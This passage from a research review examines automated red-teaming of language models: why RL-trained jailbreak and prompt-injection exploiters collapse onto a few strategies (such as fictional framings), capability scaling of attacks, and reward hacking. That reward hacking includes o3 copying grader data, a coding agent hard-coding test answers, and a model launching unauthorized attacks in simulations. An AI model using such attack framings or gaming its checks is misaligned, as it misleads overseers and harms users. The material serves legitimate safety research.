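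Czempin and Gleave suggest that Simple Push has only a handful of broad strategies, while Laser Tag allows more variation. This fits the idea that a population needs to cover a game's styles of play, and that extra members add little once it does. But the results could also mean that opponents that differ only in their random starts soon repeat each other. Attacking the same targets with exploiters that use a different search method could help distinguish the two explanations.

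### Opponents that are different for the wrong reason

Most of these methods assume a zero-sum game. When players share a goal, an exploiter that tries only to lower the target's score can wreck the task or refuse to cooperate. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, call this self-sabotage. In one of their examples, the exploiter has a move that takes a point from both players whatever the target does. The exploiter learns to play that move every time, and the target learns nothing, because no response would help.

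Self-sabotage can also make a population look more varied than it is. One method trains agents to do well with copies of themselves and badly with other members, on the theory that agents who can't work together must have different strategies. Agents can do this by sabotaging games with the others, much as agents in a competitive game can lose on purpose to produce unusual results.

Lauffer and colleagues instead require every exploiter to be rational, meaning its strategy must be the best response to at least one way its partner might play. In their example, this rules out the destructive move but still lets the exploiter punish a target that always makes the same choice. The target can then improve by varying its play.

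To enforce the rule, they give each exploiter a training partner called a manipulator. The exploiter tries only to score well alongside the manipulator, while the manipulator adjusts its play so that the exploiter learns behavior that hurts the real target's performance. The researchers discard the manipulator after training. In several cooperative games, this method produced more robust agents and populations with meaningfully different strategies.

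The rule makes no difference in zero-sum games such as Go and poker, where an exploiter that hurts the target as much as possible is already playing a best response. In other settings, it also excludes opponents that would accept a loss to do harm, so a designer who expects such opponents would need to search for them separately.

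## Why do trained exploiters settle on a few strategies?

A population of exploiters adds little if training leads every member to the same few exploits. Reinforcement learning tends to do this because it makes rewarded behavior more likely, and designers usually reward an exploiter only for beating its target. Once an exploiter has one reliable attack, training gives it no incentive to find a second.

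A narrow exploiter can still estimate exploitability well, because a best response may need only one winning strategy. It is much less useful for patching the target, even if it wins every time.

### How success crowds out variety

Many recent exploiters for language models learn by group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The exploiter writes a group of attacks on the same task, and a judge, usually another model, marks each one as a success or a failure. Each attack then gets an advantage, which compares its reward with those of the rest of the group:

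advantage of attack i = (rᵢ − r̄) / (s + η)

Here rᵢ is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, r̄ is the group's average reward, s is the standard deviation of the rewards, and η is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes attacks with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the exploiter writes eight attacks. Five use a familiar strategy, and three of those succeed. The other three each try something new, and one succeeds. Half of the eight attacks succeed, so r̄ and s are both 0.5. Each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1.

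| Strategy | Attempts | Successes | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 5 | 3 | +1 |
| Three new ones, tried once each | 3 | 1 | −1 |

The new strategy that worked gets the same reward as another success with the familiar one, and on balance this round makes the exploiter less likely to experiment. If all eight attacks in a later round succeed, every advantage is zero, and the reward no longer changes the exploiter's behavior.

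Which strategy becomes the familiar one can also depend on luck. When only one attack in eight succeeds, its advantage is about 2.6, so training strongly reinforces whichever strategy happens to work first.

Small differences in success rate can then compound. As a rough illustration, suppose an exploiter starts by using two strategies equally, one that succeeds 60% of the time and one that succeeds 50% of the time. If each update scales their shares in proportion to their success rates, the better strategy makes up about 99% of attacks after 24 updates. The exploiter's overall success rate has risen from 55% to about 60%, but it has lost nearly all its variety.

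Designers usually add a penalty that keeps the exploiter close to the model it started from, which preserves some variety. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes what happens as this penalty weakens. Ideally, training would remove the original model's failures and keep its successes in their original proportions. But a real network usually can't represent that distribution exactly, and the paper argues that training then tends to end up producing only a few of the successful outputs.

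The same narrowing occurs when there is no target to beat. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested models on coding and planning problems that have several correct solutions. Training on success alone substantially reduced the variety of solutions at all three model sizes. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) found that GRPO rarely reinforced correct solutions to which the model assigned low probability. GRPO's formula doesn't disfavor these solutions, so the paper suggests that the optimizer, the procedure that turns advantages into changes to the network, may be the cause.

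### More success, less variety

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, trained exploiters to get language models to comply with harmful requests, using a GRPO-based method they call AdvGRPO. Training raised a 14-billion-parameter exploiter's success rate in single-message attacks on GPT-4.1 from 23% to 79%, but the exploiter came to rely on a few framings, mostly fictional ones. The reward also scored how well the exploiter wrote its prompts, but gave no credit for trying a new strategy.

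Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two ways of making the exploiter's word choice less predictable. The first raised the average distance between attacks from 0.30 to 0.34 but cut the success rate from 84% to 73%. The attacks had more varied settings but still relied on much the same idea, and applying the method more strongly made the text incoherent. The second method had no noticeable effect on variety or success. They conclude that a remedy has to reward different strategies, because varied wording is not enough.

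Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured the loss of variety in three separate runs. The exploiter had 14 billion parameters, the target was a smaller model called Phi-4-mini, and the exploiter's only reward was for success. Tava used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts are close together. The measure compares attacks written for the same harmful request:

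diversity retained = average distance between attacks now / average distance before training

After 24 exploiter updates, the three runs kept 63%, 61% and 63% of their initial diversity, while the share of test requests on which the first attack succeeded rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. Diversity didn't fall immediately. In two runs it first rose well above its starting level, so a short test might have suggested that training made the exploiter more varied.

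Part of the decline in diversity occurred because the attacks grew longer, and longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the runs retained 0.68 to 0.72 of their diversity. Tava also stopped training after seeing the diversity scores fall, which may slightly exaggerate the final drop.

Two runs lost about the same amount of diversity by Tava's measure but ended with different mixes of strategies. By the end of one run, 79% of successful attacks used a single broad strategy. In the other, four strategies each accounted for between 17% and 32%, but the attacks within each strategy had probably become more alike. A designer therefore can't tell from a fall to 0.63 on this measure how many exploit classes the search has stopped covering.

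### Tracing the cause

In a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), Tava asked whether exploiters settle on a few strategies because the target keeps learning to resist them. One exploiter trained against a learning target and another against a frozen one. A third also trained against a learning target, but changed half as much at each update.

| Exploiter | Diversity retained after 12 updates | After 24 updates |
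|---|---|---|
| Learning target | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Frozen target | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Learning target, half speed | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Exploiters can therefore narrow to a few strategies without an adapting target, and in this experiment an adapting target seems to have delayed the narrowing. It would explain the delay if the target learns to resist the exploiter's most common attack, making the alternatives relatively more rewarding for a while. The half-speed exploiter kept more variety in its attacks partly because it had learned less. After 12 updates, 16% of its attacks succeeded, compared with 50% for the full-speed exploiter against a learning target.

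The gap at 12 updates is probably smaller than it looks. Tava's three earlier runs, which also used a learning target, retained between 0.70 and 0.76 at that point, so 0.89 was unusually high. The experiment had only one run of each kind. The first two exploiters had identical settings until the first target update, but by then their scores differed by 0.16.

Tava considered six possible causes of the narrowing:

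| Possible cause | Main evidence | Tava's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| The target adapts | Variety also fell against a frozen target | Affects the timing, but not required |
| Some attacks work better than others | Attacks resembling earlier successes succeeded 10 to 15 points more often | Present in every run, source unknown |
| The reward reinforces successes | Successful attacks were more alike than attacks in general in all 72 earlier updates | Fits the evidence, not tested directly |
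| Each update uses only some of the attacks | The chosen attacks were as varied as the rest | Ruled out |
| A few very large updates | The half-speed exploiter narrowed with only small ones | Ruled out as the main cause |
| The measure itself | Adjusting for length raised the scores by 0.05 to 0.14 | Explains part of the decline |

The second and third causes work together. If some attacks succeed more often, the exploiter is rewarded more for them and produces more of them in the next round, as in the worked example above. But Tava did not test whether changing the reward stops the narrowing, or measure whether particular attacks became more likely after they succeeded. The study also used only one judge, so some attacks might succeed more often because of that judge's preferences and not because of a weakness in the target.

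The exploiter mostly stopped producing attacks that worked about half the time because others worked somewhat better. Near the end of the run with a learning target, between 83% and 88% of training attacks began with the same four words. These attacks succeeded 62% of the time, while attacks with other openings succeeded 52% of the time. A designer can recover some of the lost variety by saving successful attacks from the whole of training, not only from the finished exploiter.

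The models were small and wrote single messages, and all the diversity scores came from one embedding model. The target also learned very little at each update, so training it more thoroughly might have done more to push the exploiter toward new attacks.

### What a narrow exploiter does to its target

A target that trains against a narrow exploiter may learn to resist only the attacks that exploiter uses most. Bullwinkel and colleagues found some evidence of this in the targets they co-trained. On a standard set of harmful requests, their best target complied 4.7% of the time, the same as a target trained by another method, AdvGame. On two collections of attacks unlike those in its training, it complied 21% and 24% of the time, compared with 8.5% and 10% for AdvGame's target. It still complied less often than the untrained model, which did so 86% and 39% of the time.

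Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the exploiter's narrowness "may explain" the difference. Three more runs of the full method, with somewhat shorter training, gave similar averages, so bad luck in a single run probably doesn't explain it. But AdvGame uses a different learning algorithm, which could also explain the difference.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence from two prompt-injection exploiters. It trained one copy of a small model on each exploiter's successful attacks. One exploiter had succeeded in 69% of its attempts during training and the other in 33%, but the copy trained on the more successful exploiter's attacks was less robust. The strongest of three unfamiliar attacks broke it 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the other copy.

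He and colleagues found that both exploiters kept returning to similar strategies, which they think partly explains the result. The exploiters also differed in other ways, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of variety. It does show that an exploiter's success rate can be a misleading guide to how useful its attacks are for training, which is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the capability reading.

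### Rewarding an exploiter for being different

The obvious remedy is to reward novelty, but the designer then has to decide what counts as new. Diversity measures for game-playing populations raised the same problem. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues compared several approaches at OpenAI in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024). In the table, variety is the average distance between attacks.

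| Exploiter | Variety | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, with no training | 0.24 | 1% |
| Rewarded for success only | 0.02 | 96% |
| Also rewarded for differing from earlier attacks | 0.08 | 69% |
| Given separate goals | 0.11 | 89% |
| Given separate goals and rewarded for new styles | 0.14 | 79% |

The novelty reward in the third row quadrupled the measured variety, but Beutel and colleagues say the attacks still looked "fairly uniform to the human eye". An exploiter can also raise its distance score by adding irrelevant text, so they penalized length.

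Their own method has a language model write many different goals, then trains the exploiter to pursue whichever goal it receives. In the most elaborate version, the exploiter makes several attempts at each goal and receives a higher reward when a new attempt differs in style from earlier ones. To measure style, the researchers remove the part of each attempt's embedding that reflects the goal.

Even so, the exploiters often ignored their goals. The version in the fourth row achieved its assigned goal only 15% of the time, and the multi-attempt versions did so 3% of the time. The reward also counted general harmfulness, which was easier to achieve. In a separate prompt-injection experiment, exploiters could succeed only by meeting the assigned goal. There, the trained exploiters remained nearly as varied as the untrained one and succeeded 32% to 42% of the time. Separate goals thus help most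 when the exploiter can't earn much reward without pursuing them.

But attacks with different goals can belong to the same exploit class. Beutel and colleagues noticed that some followed almost the same pattern. Ordinary embeddings can hide this repetition. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the embeddings of two attacks are much more similar when the attacks share a topic but use different strategies than when they share a strategy but cover different topics. Rewarding an exploiter for raw embedding distance therefore mostly encourages it to change the topic. Tava's measure avoids this problem by comparing only attacks written for the same request.

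Song and colleagues instead have a judge label the strategies in each attack, and they give extra reward for strategies that are rare within the group. Only attacks that work well enough qualify, so an exploiter isn't rewarded for being different but ineffective. Their exploiter found 1.6 to 2 times as many distinct successful strategies as the strongest alternatives, counted with a separate list of strategies that they hadn't used in training. This is better evidence than a higher distance score. But during training the judge chooses labels from a fixed list, so an exploiter gets no extra reward for inventing a strategy that isn't on it.

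He and colleagues try to avoid that limit by building the list from the exploiter's own discoveries. Their method breaks successful attacks into reusable components and rewards a new success when the existing components can't explain it. In principle, this could recognize a strategy nobody has named. On one benchmark, the resulting targets failed at most 10% of the time against persistent attackers. He and colleagues also changed how the targets trained, so this figure doesn't show how much the extra variety contributed.

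A simpler remedy is to rehearse old discoveries. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* stored one correct example of each type of solution and had the model rehearse all types equally, which raised both accuracy and variety. Rehearsing attacks in the same way would stop an exploiter from abandoning exploit classes it had already found, but would not directly lead it to new ones.

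### Patching the target to push the exploiter elsewhere

Designers can also keep the reward unchanged and make the old attacks stop working. In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) periodically train the target to refuse the attacks found so far. They then reset the exploiter to its original state so that it doesn't keep trying variations on the attacks it had settled on. Tava's targets also learned during training, but Tava never reset the exploiters.

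Yun and colleagues tested the method by hardening two copies of a target, one with attacks from their search and one with attacks from the same kind of search without patching. Their search's attacks beat the second copy 31% of the time, while attacks from the search without patching beat the first copy only 0.07% of the time. Results varied widely between runs, but three other targets showed a similar gap. Patching added only about 6% to the training time.

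The new search also covered six of a safety classifier's 11 harm categories, while examples from each older method fell into only one, even though some of those older attacks had seemed varied when measured by embedding distance. But these categories describe the topic of a harmful request, not how an attack gets past the target's defenses, so attacks in six categories could belong to fewer than six exploit classes.

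Some of the new attacks may also exploit the classifier instead of the target. One listed example is a routine question about medical treatment, which the classifier flagged as harmful specialized advice. The same classifier provided the exploiter's reward and defined the categories. Beutel and colleagues warn that in automated red-teaming generally, an exploiter can earn its reward by fooling the grader.

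Variety stopped increasing after five rounds of patching. Yun and colleagues take this as a sign that a few rounds are enough, but five categories were still missing, so the search may just have been unable to find more, much as exploiters in Go stalled before finding better cyclic attacks. Resetting the exploiter could contribute, as restarts may have in StarCraft II, because an exploit that takes a long time to learn might never appear between resets.

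A small quantum computing experiment shows how patching a target can change an exploiter's attack without necessarily leading it to a new class of exploit. Quantum computers make frequent errors, and a program called a decoder uses check measurements to work out whether an error has changed the stored information. In *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning*, Ikeda (2025) trained an exploiter to flip bits in the measurement record until a neural-network decoder reported an error that wasn't there. It succeeded 91.2% of the time, usually by flipping a single bit, which was nearly always the same one.

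Ikeda retrained the decoder on these attacks, and the old exploiter's success rate fell to 16.2%. A new exploiter, trained from scratch against the retrained decoder, then learned to attack a different bit. Both bits come from the final round of measurements, and Ikeda suggests that the original decoder relied too heavily on that round. If so, retraining may have fixed one instance of this weakness and left another, as training on particular rings did in Go. Ikeda instead presents the second attack as a new vulnerability.

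Finding out whether the second weak point had been there from the start didn't require a learned exploiter. Each record contained only eight bits, so a program could test every single-bit flip on every record, before and after the patch.

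## Do more capable exploiters find what weaker ones miss?

Reinforcement learning changes an exploiter's habits along with its skill, so we can learn little about capability alone from the exploiters that settled on a few strategies. A better test keeps the search method fixed and changes the model that runs it. Language models suit this test because weak and strong models can follow the same attack instructions. In the largest such study, more capable models were better exploiters, and a simple curve predicted their success fairly well. This is the best evidence that exploiter searches reveal what stronger agents could do, but all the exploiters in the study followed methods that people had designed.

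### The capability gap

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to fulfil requests it would normally refuse. They matched 22 exploiters with 29 targets, for more than 600 pairs. Every exploiter used the same four published methods. Three try to break the target with a single message, and the fourth, Crescendo, works up to the harmful request over a conversation. Each exploiter got up to 25 tries at each request. For each pair, they counted how many of 50 requests the target fulfilled under the most successful of the four methods.

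Many models refuse to write attacks, which would make them look like weak exploiters. To remove these refusals, Panfilov and colleagues retrained each exploiter on about 1,500 harmful examples. They then measured its capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Average attack success rose almost in a straight line with the exam score (rank correlation above 0.84). More capable models were also harder to break.

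To combine the two effects, the researchers compared the scores of each pair:

capability gap = logit(exploiter's score) − logit(target's score)

Here logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches differences near 0 and 1. Going from 90% to 95% on the exam counts for almost four times as much as going from 50% to 55%. For each target, they then fitted a straight line to the results of all its exploiters:

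logit(success rate) = k · gap + b

In ordinary percentages, this line becomes an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. The number k sets how steep the curve is, and b sets how well an exploiter does against a target with the same score. The medians across targets were k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. The table uses these values for an exploiter that scores 62%, about the highest of any exploiter in the study.

| Target's exam score | Capability gap | Predicted success rate |
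|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.90 | 68% |
| 62% | 0 | 31% |
| 80% | −0.90 | 9% |

The curve that Panfilov and colleagues fitted to the Qwen2.5 family of models also closely predicted the results against reasoning models from Google and OpenAI, which they had left out of the fit. These targets were all more capable than any of the exploiters, so the test shows only that the curve can predict how weak exploiters do against strong targets. A designer with a new model usually wants to know how it will hold up against stronger exploiters, and nobody could check that part of the curve for the most capable targets.

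### What the curve leaves out

Three versions of Llama 2 and an early Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters were exceptions to the trend among the 29 targets. These four resisted even much more capable exploiters. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that the models' safety training was responsible. Llama 2 is known for refusing even some harmless requests, and the Llama 3 model seems to have had adversarial training. Later Llama models followed the trend. A target's exam score is thus only a rough guide to its defenses, so a designer can't assume that two equally capable models are equally safe.

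The attack method matters too. When the researchers fitted a separate curve for each method, the stronger methods kept working at larger capability gaps. TAP did best overall, but Crescendo and PAP did better against the more robust targets. Changing the judge that graded the attacks made much less difference. A better judge was better at picking the most promising attack, but it hardly changed the share of requests on which at least one of the 25 attempts worked. The exploiter's capability therefore seems to affect the attacks it writes, and not just how well it chooses among them.

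The curve may not predict a new class of exploit, because the exploiter's instructions include examples of attacks that people selected. The study therefore mainly measures how well models of different capability carry out familiar ideas such as role-playing and emotional appeals. Panfilov and colleagues point out that some effective strategies came from people and don't emerge naturally from automated searches, such as asking about a harmful activity in the past tense or splitting the request into harmless-looking pieces. Once someone has discovered such a strategy, it often works on many models.

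In the toy model's terms, the study shows that pᵢ rises with capability for exploit classes that the instructions already point toward. It doesn't show whether a more capable exploiter would reach classes where pᵢ has so far been zero. The success rate counts harmful requests rather than exploit classes, so an exploiter could raise it from 30% to 80% by using one strategy more skillfully.

Specialized training can also make an exploiter stronger than the curve predicts. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their framework may not capture a weak model that training turns into a much stronger attacker. GPT-Red, for example, kept making progress on tasks where the general model it came from had stalled. But Panfilov and colleagues also note that exploiters trained against a particular target often do poorly against newer ones.

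These limits affect the study's forecast about human red-teamers. Panfilov and colleagues assume that a person would score 89.8% on the exam, and predict that people will become less effective as models overtake them. Against a target scoring 95%, the median curve gives a success rate of about 11%. But a person who finds a trick on one request can reuse it on the next, and the four methods don't imitate this. Kellin Pelrine's wins over superhuman Go engines are a reason to be cautious about the forecast, because he was far weaker than the engines at ordinary Go and beat them with one very good idea he had learned.

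### When larger agents started gaming their reward

A jailbreak study can show steady improvement, but an exploit can also appear suddenly as capability grows. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found several examples in an older kind of system. Designers often can't measure what they want, so they train an agent on a proxy that is easier to measure. The agent is reward hacking when it exploits this scoring rule, getting a high score on the proxy by undermining the real goal.

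Pan and colleagues wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated environments: road traffic, the response to COVID, insulin treatment for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents of different sizes on each proxy, varying the number of network parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In some environments, they also varied how long the agent trained, how precisely it could act or how well it could observe its surroundings. Larger agents usually scored higher on the proxy. For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as agent size increased, and in four of those five it fell sharply at a particular size.

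In one traffic simulation, the agent controls cars that need to merge onto a highway. The real goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. Smaller agents merged, which slowed the other cars a little. Above a certain size, agents instead stopped their cars before the merge and left them there.

A made-up example shows how a car can raise the proxy, average speed, by not merging. Suppose there are 19 cars on the highway and one waiting to join. If it merges, every car slows to 20 meters per second, so the average is 20. If it stays put, its passengers never get to work, but the other 19 cars travel at 25 meters per second and the average across all 20 cars is 23.75.

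Here, more capable exploiters clearly seem to have found what weaker ones missed. But the smaller agents gave little warning of what the larger ones would do, which makes extrapolation difficult. The exploit also may not have required much skill. Stopping a car is easy, and training may have converged on merging in the smaller networks before they tried the alternative. Pan and colleagues describe their agents' power as the range of strategies they can effectively search, which depends on network size, training time and the available actions and observations. Their experiments therefore changed capability and the search distribution together.

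Greater capability did not always lower the true reward. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the agent for surviving long and shooting little, while the true reward was the game's score. Larger agents flew better and survived longer, so they also scored more points. But some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, which let them survive without playing.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found a different result with language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They trained models of two sizes to score well on a learned reward model, then compared those scores with the scores from a second reward model that stood in for the real goal. The larger model did better overall, but the gap between the two scores grew to about the same size for both models. So even the early studies did not show a general rule that bigger agents exploit a flawed reward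 more.

### Finding an exploit and choosing to use it

Recent tests of language models seem to contradict each other about capability, partly because they measure different things. To exploit a weakness, a model has to find it and then use it. For a single exploit, roughly:

observed rate = chance of finding it × chance of using it once found

A model that finds an exploit 10% of the time and always uses it has an exploitation rate of 10%. A more capable model might find the exploit 80% of the time but use it in only 1% of those cases, for a rate of 0.8%. An observer who sees only the rates would think the second model was worse at finding exploits. Panfilov and colleagues reduced this problem by removing their exploiters' refusals, but most tests of reward hacking don't change how willing the model is to use an exploit.

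*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on realistic office and programming tasks that also offered shortcuts. One task requires searching a large log file for certain records, which takes about eight steps without a shortcut. OpenAI's o3 instead copied the answers from a folder of the grader's data in two steps. Thaman's software flagged exploits at rates from 0% to 13.9% across the models. The table shows results for four of the models on the standard tasks and on harder versions with the same shortcuts.

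| Model | Standard tasks solved | Exploit rate, standard | Exploit rate, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved almost the same share of tasks, but only o3 took shortcuts on the standard versions. Ability does not easily explain this difference. DeepSeek's R1-Zero and V3 share the same architecture and initial training, but R1-Zero then learned mainly by reinforcement learning, while V3's later training relied more on imitating good answers. Thaman treats the difference in their results as strong evidence that training dominated by reinforcement learning encourages reward hacking, but not as proof, because their training also differed in other ways.

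The harder tasks required more work to solve honestly but didn't add any shortcuts, and the exploit rate rose for all 13 models. The increase for Claude Opus 4.5 is too small to be reliable by itself. The overall pattern suggests that models often pass up exploits they could use, but do so less when solving the task honestly is harder. A low exploit rate on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model can't find exploits.

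A more capable model might also cheat in ways the test doesn't detect. Thaman's software looked for known signs of cheating, such as reading the grader's files. A manual check of 50 runs it had cleared found no missed exploits, but Thaman warns that future models may use new strategies that the rules don't cover. If so, the measured rate could fall even as exploits became more sophisticated.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, found that stronger models appeared to game tests less. They gave coding agents 30 large projects, from a small program for reading data files to a whole operating system. The agents could run a set of visible tests, each covering one feature. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together, as the instructions required. The researchers call the difference the reward hacking gap:

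reward hacking gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Almost every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but those with higher scores on MMLU, an older version of the exam that Panfilov and colleagues used, passed more of the hidden ones, so the gap between their visible and hidden pass rates was smaller. The measure's name is a little misleading, though, because Zhao and colleagues found few deliberate exploits when they examined the programs. Most of the gap came from programs whose parts worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its features couldn't share information. Better programmers make fewer mistakes like this, so the trend mostly shows that stronger models are more competent. It is weak evidence of whether they are worse at finding exploits or less willing to use them.

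The most blatant exploit in SpecBench shows that the search can also determine which solution is kept. The task was to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. OpenAI's coding agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table, where its own "compiler" looked up the answers. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program kept the lookup table because it ranked candidates by their visible score.

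Giving the agents more search steps did not reliably shrink the gap, and the worst cases often got worse. Adding visible tests that combined several features cut the gap from 35 points to 9 on the database task but widened it by 25 points on the compiler task. Designers can sometimes remove the opportunity to exploit instead. When Thaman restricted file access and tightened the grading, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the models solved about as many tasks as before.

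A model's inclination to exploit also depends on who wants the exploit. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in jailbreak tests about hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Astra carried out unauthorized attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A model can thus become better at refusing attackers and also more likely to attack on its own initiative. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) recommends reporting capability and safe behavior separately instead of combining them into one score, which would avoid some of this confusion.

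### The network that GPT-5.6 Sol never broke

AISI has since compared the same two generations of model with their safeguards against hacking turned off. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The models started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to gain control of the research division's Windows systems. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished.

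Capability is the most natural explanation. AISI gave the models a goal but no route, and the models ran experiments, combined what they had learned from different systems and built their own tools. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had not seen this kind of behavior in its earlier simulations. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, also found broad improvement on other tasks. In one set of challenges, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

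These other gains are large but gradual, whereas the network result went from never to always. In a long attack, gradual gains can produce a jump like that. AISI's earlier simulation, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. If a model gets one try at each step and has a 90% chance of completing it, it finishes the whole attack about 3% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes 72% of the time. This is only an illustration, since real agents can retry a step or find a way around it. But it shows how a modest improvement in ordinary skills could look like a sudden new ability, even if the stronger model finds no weakness that the weaker one could never have found.

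Budget could also matter, since AISI found that models kept making progress in The Last Ones when allowed more tokens, the small pieces of text that they read and write. The fairest comparison would give GPT-5.6 Sol at least as many tokens as its successors needed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, 73 million tokens and $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and $429. The newest model did better with less time and money, which is hard to explain by budget alone.

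A mistake in the router's settings made the task easier than AISI had planned, because it let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. There were also no human defenders, and AISI had disabled one of Windows's security features for technical reasons. These advantages may help explain why the newer models succeeded every time, but if GPT-5.6 Sol had them too, they don't explain why it did worse. AISI plans to test future models from both inside and outside the network.

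AISI, which ran the test, had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the simulation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Its statistical trends had also underestimated the pace of progress. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports its November 2025 estimate that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on did substantially better than either trend predicted. The capability reading may well be right that capability drives success at finding exploits, but that would not give designers a reliable forecast.

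### HAWK and the limits of expert review

In the other recent case, the weaker searchers were people. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way for a computer to check that a message came from the holder of a secret key. It was designed to resist quantum computers and was a candidate for a US government standard. It had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview then took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 to find a much faster attack.

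HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that efficiently finding a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could speed up an attack, but they hadn't settled whether one could be found efficiently in HAWK. Claude found one, which cut the expected work of recovering the key for a small version of the scheme from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The full-size versions are still impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers intended.

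The attack required mathematical ability, and the researcher who supervised it was not an expert on lattices and mostly helped with organization. Anthropic writes that a year earlier, language models couldn't break the most basic ciphers, so a large budget would probably not have been enough for those models. Claude later found a practical attack on a shortened version of another cipher, LEA, which makes it less likely that the first attack was luck.

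But Claude also had time, and it worked as a team of agents that could run calculations and read published research. One agent rejected the key idea as unworkable, and a second pursued it and made it work. Both agents were the same model, but a search with only the first might have failed. In the toy model, this is the benefit of raising N, the number of runs, with capability unchanged.

In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green writes that the attack on HAWK needed no fundamentally new mathematics and applied well-known tools more completely than anyone had before. He also thinks that too few people have studied the mathematical problems behind this kind of cryptography to be sure that no good attacks remain. On his account, HAWK had survived partly because experts had put so little effort into attacking it.

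The comparison with human reviewers can't show how much each factor contributed, because Claude differed from them in knowledge, methods and working time. Anthropic doesn't report trying a weaker model on HAWK. To isolate the effect of capability, researchers could give older models the same tools and budget without showing them the published attack, or repeat the test on schemes with planted flaws.

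Anthropic's work on AES, the most widely used encryption standard of its type, is a cleaner comparison because the model stayed the same. The researchers asked Claude to improve on the best attacks against shortened versions of the cipher. At first, Claude hardly tried, concluding that there was nothing easy to find in such a heavily studied cipher and suggesting a different target.

One researcher then told Claude that models tend to assume the problem is impossible and need a lot of prompting. Claude rewrote the instructions for its team of agents, telling them to look for truly new ideas. After more encouragement and several days of work, it found an attack on a seven-round version of AES that was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. The full cipher has at least ten rounds, and even the attack on seven would take far too many resources to carry out. But anyone who had stopped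 after the first runs would have concluded that Claude couldn't find the attack.

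## Do different search methods find different weaknesses?

Claude found the attack on seven-round AES only after a researcher changed how it searched. Studies of language-model defenses have made similar comparisons on many more targets, keeping each target fixed and varying the search, unlike the experiments behind the capability-gap curve. They show that a target can look almost perfectly safe under one search and fail nearly every time under another.

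### Twelve defenses, tested again

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The designers of most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. They had mainly tested them with static attacks, which reuse a fixed set of known prompts, or with general-purpose searches on small budgets.

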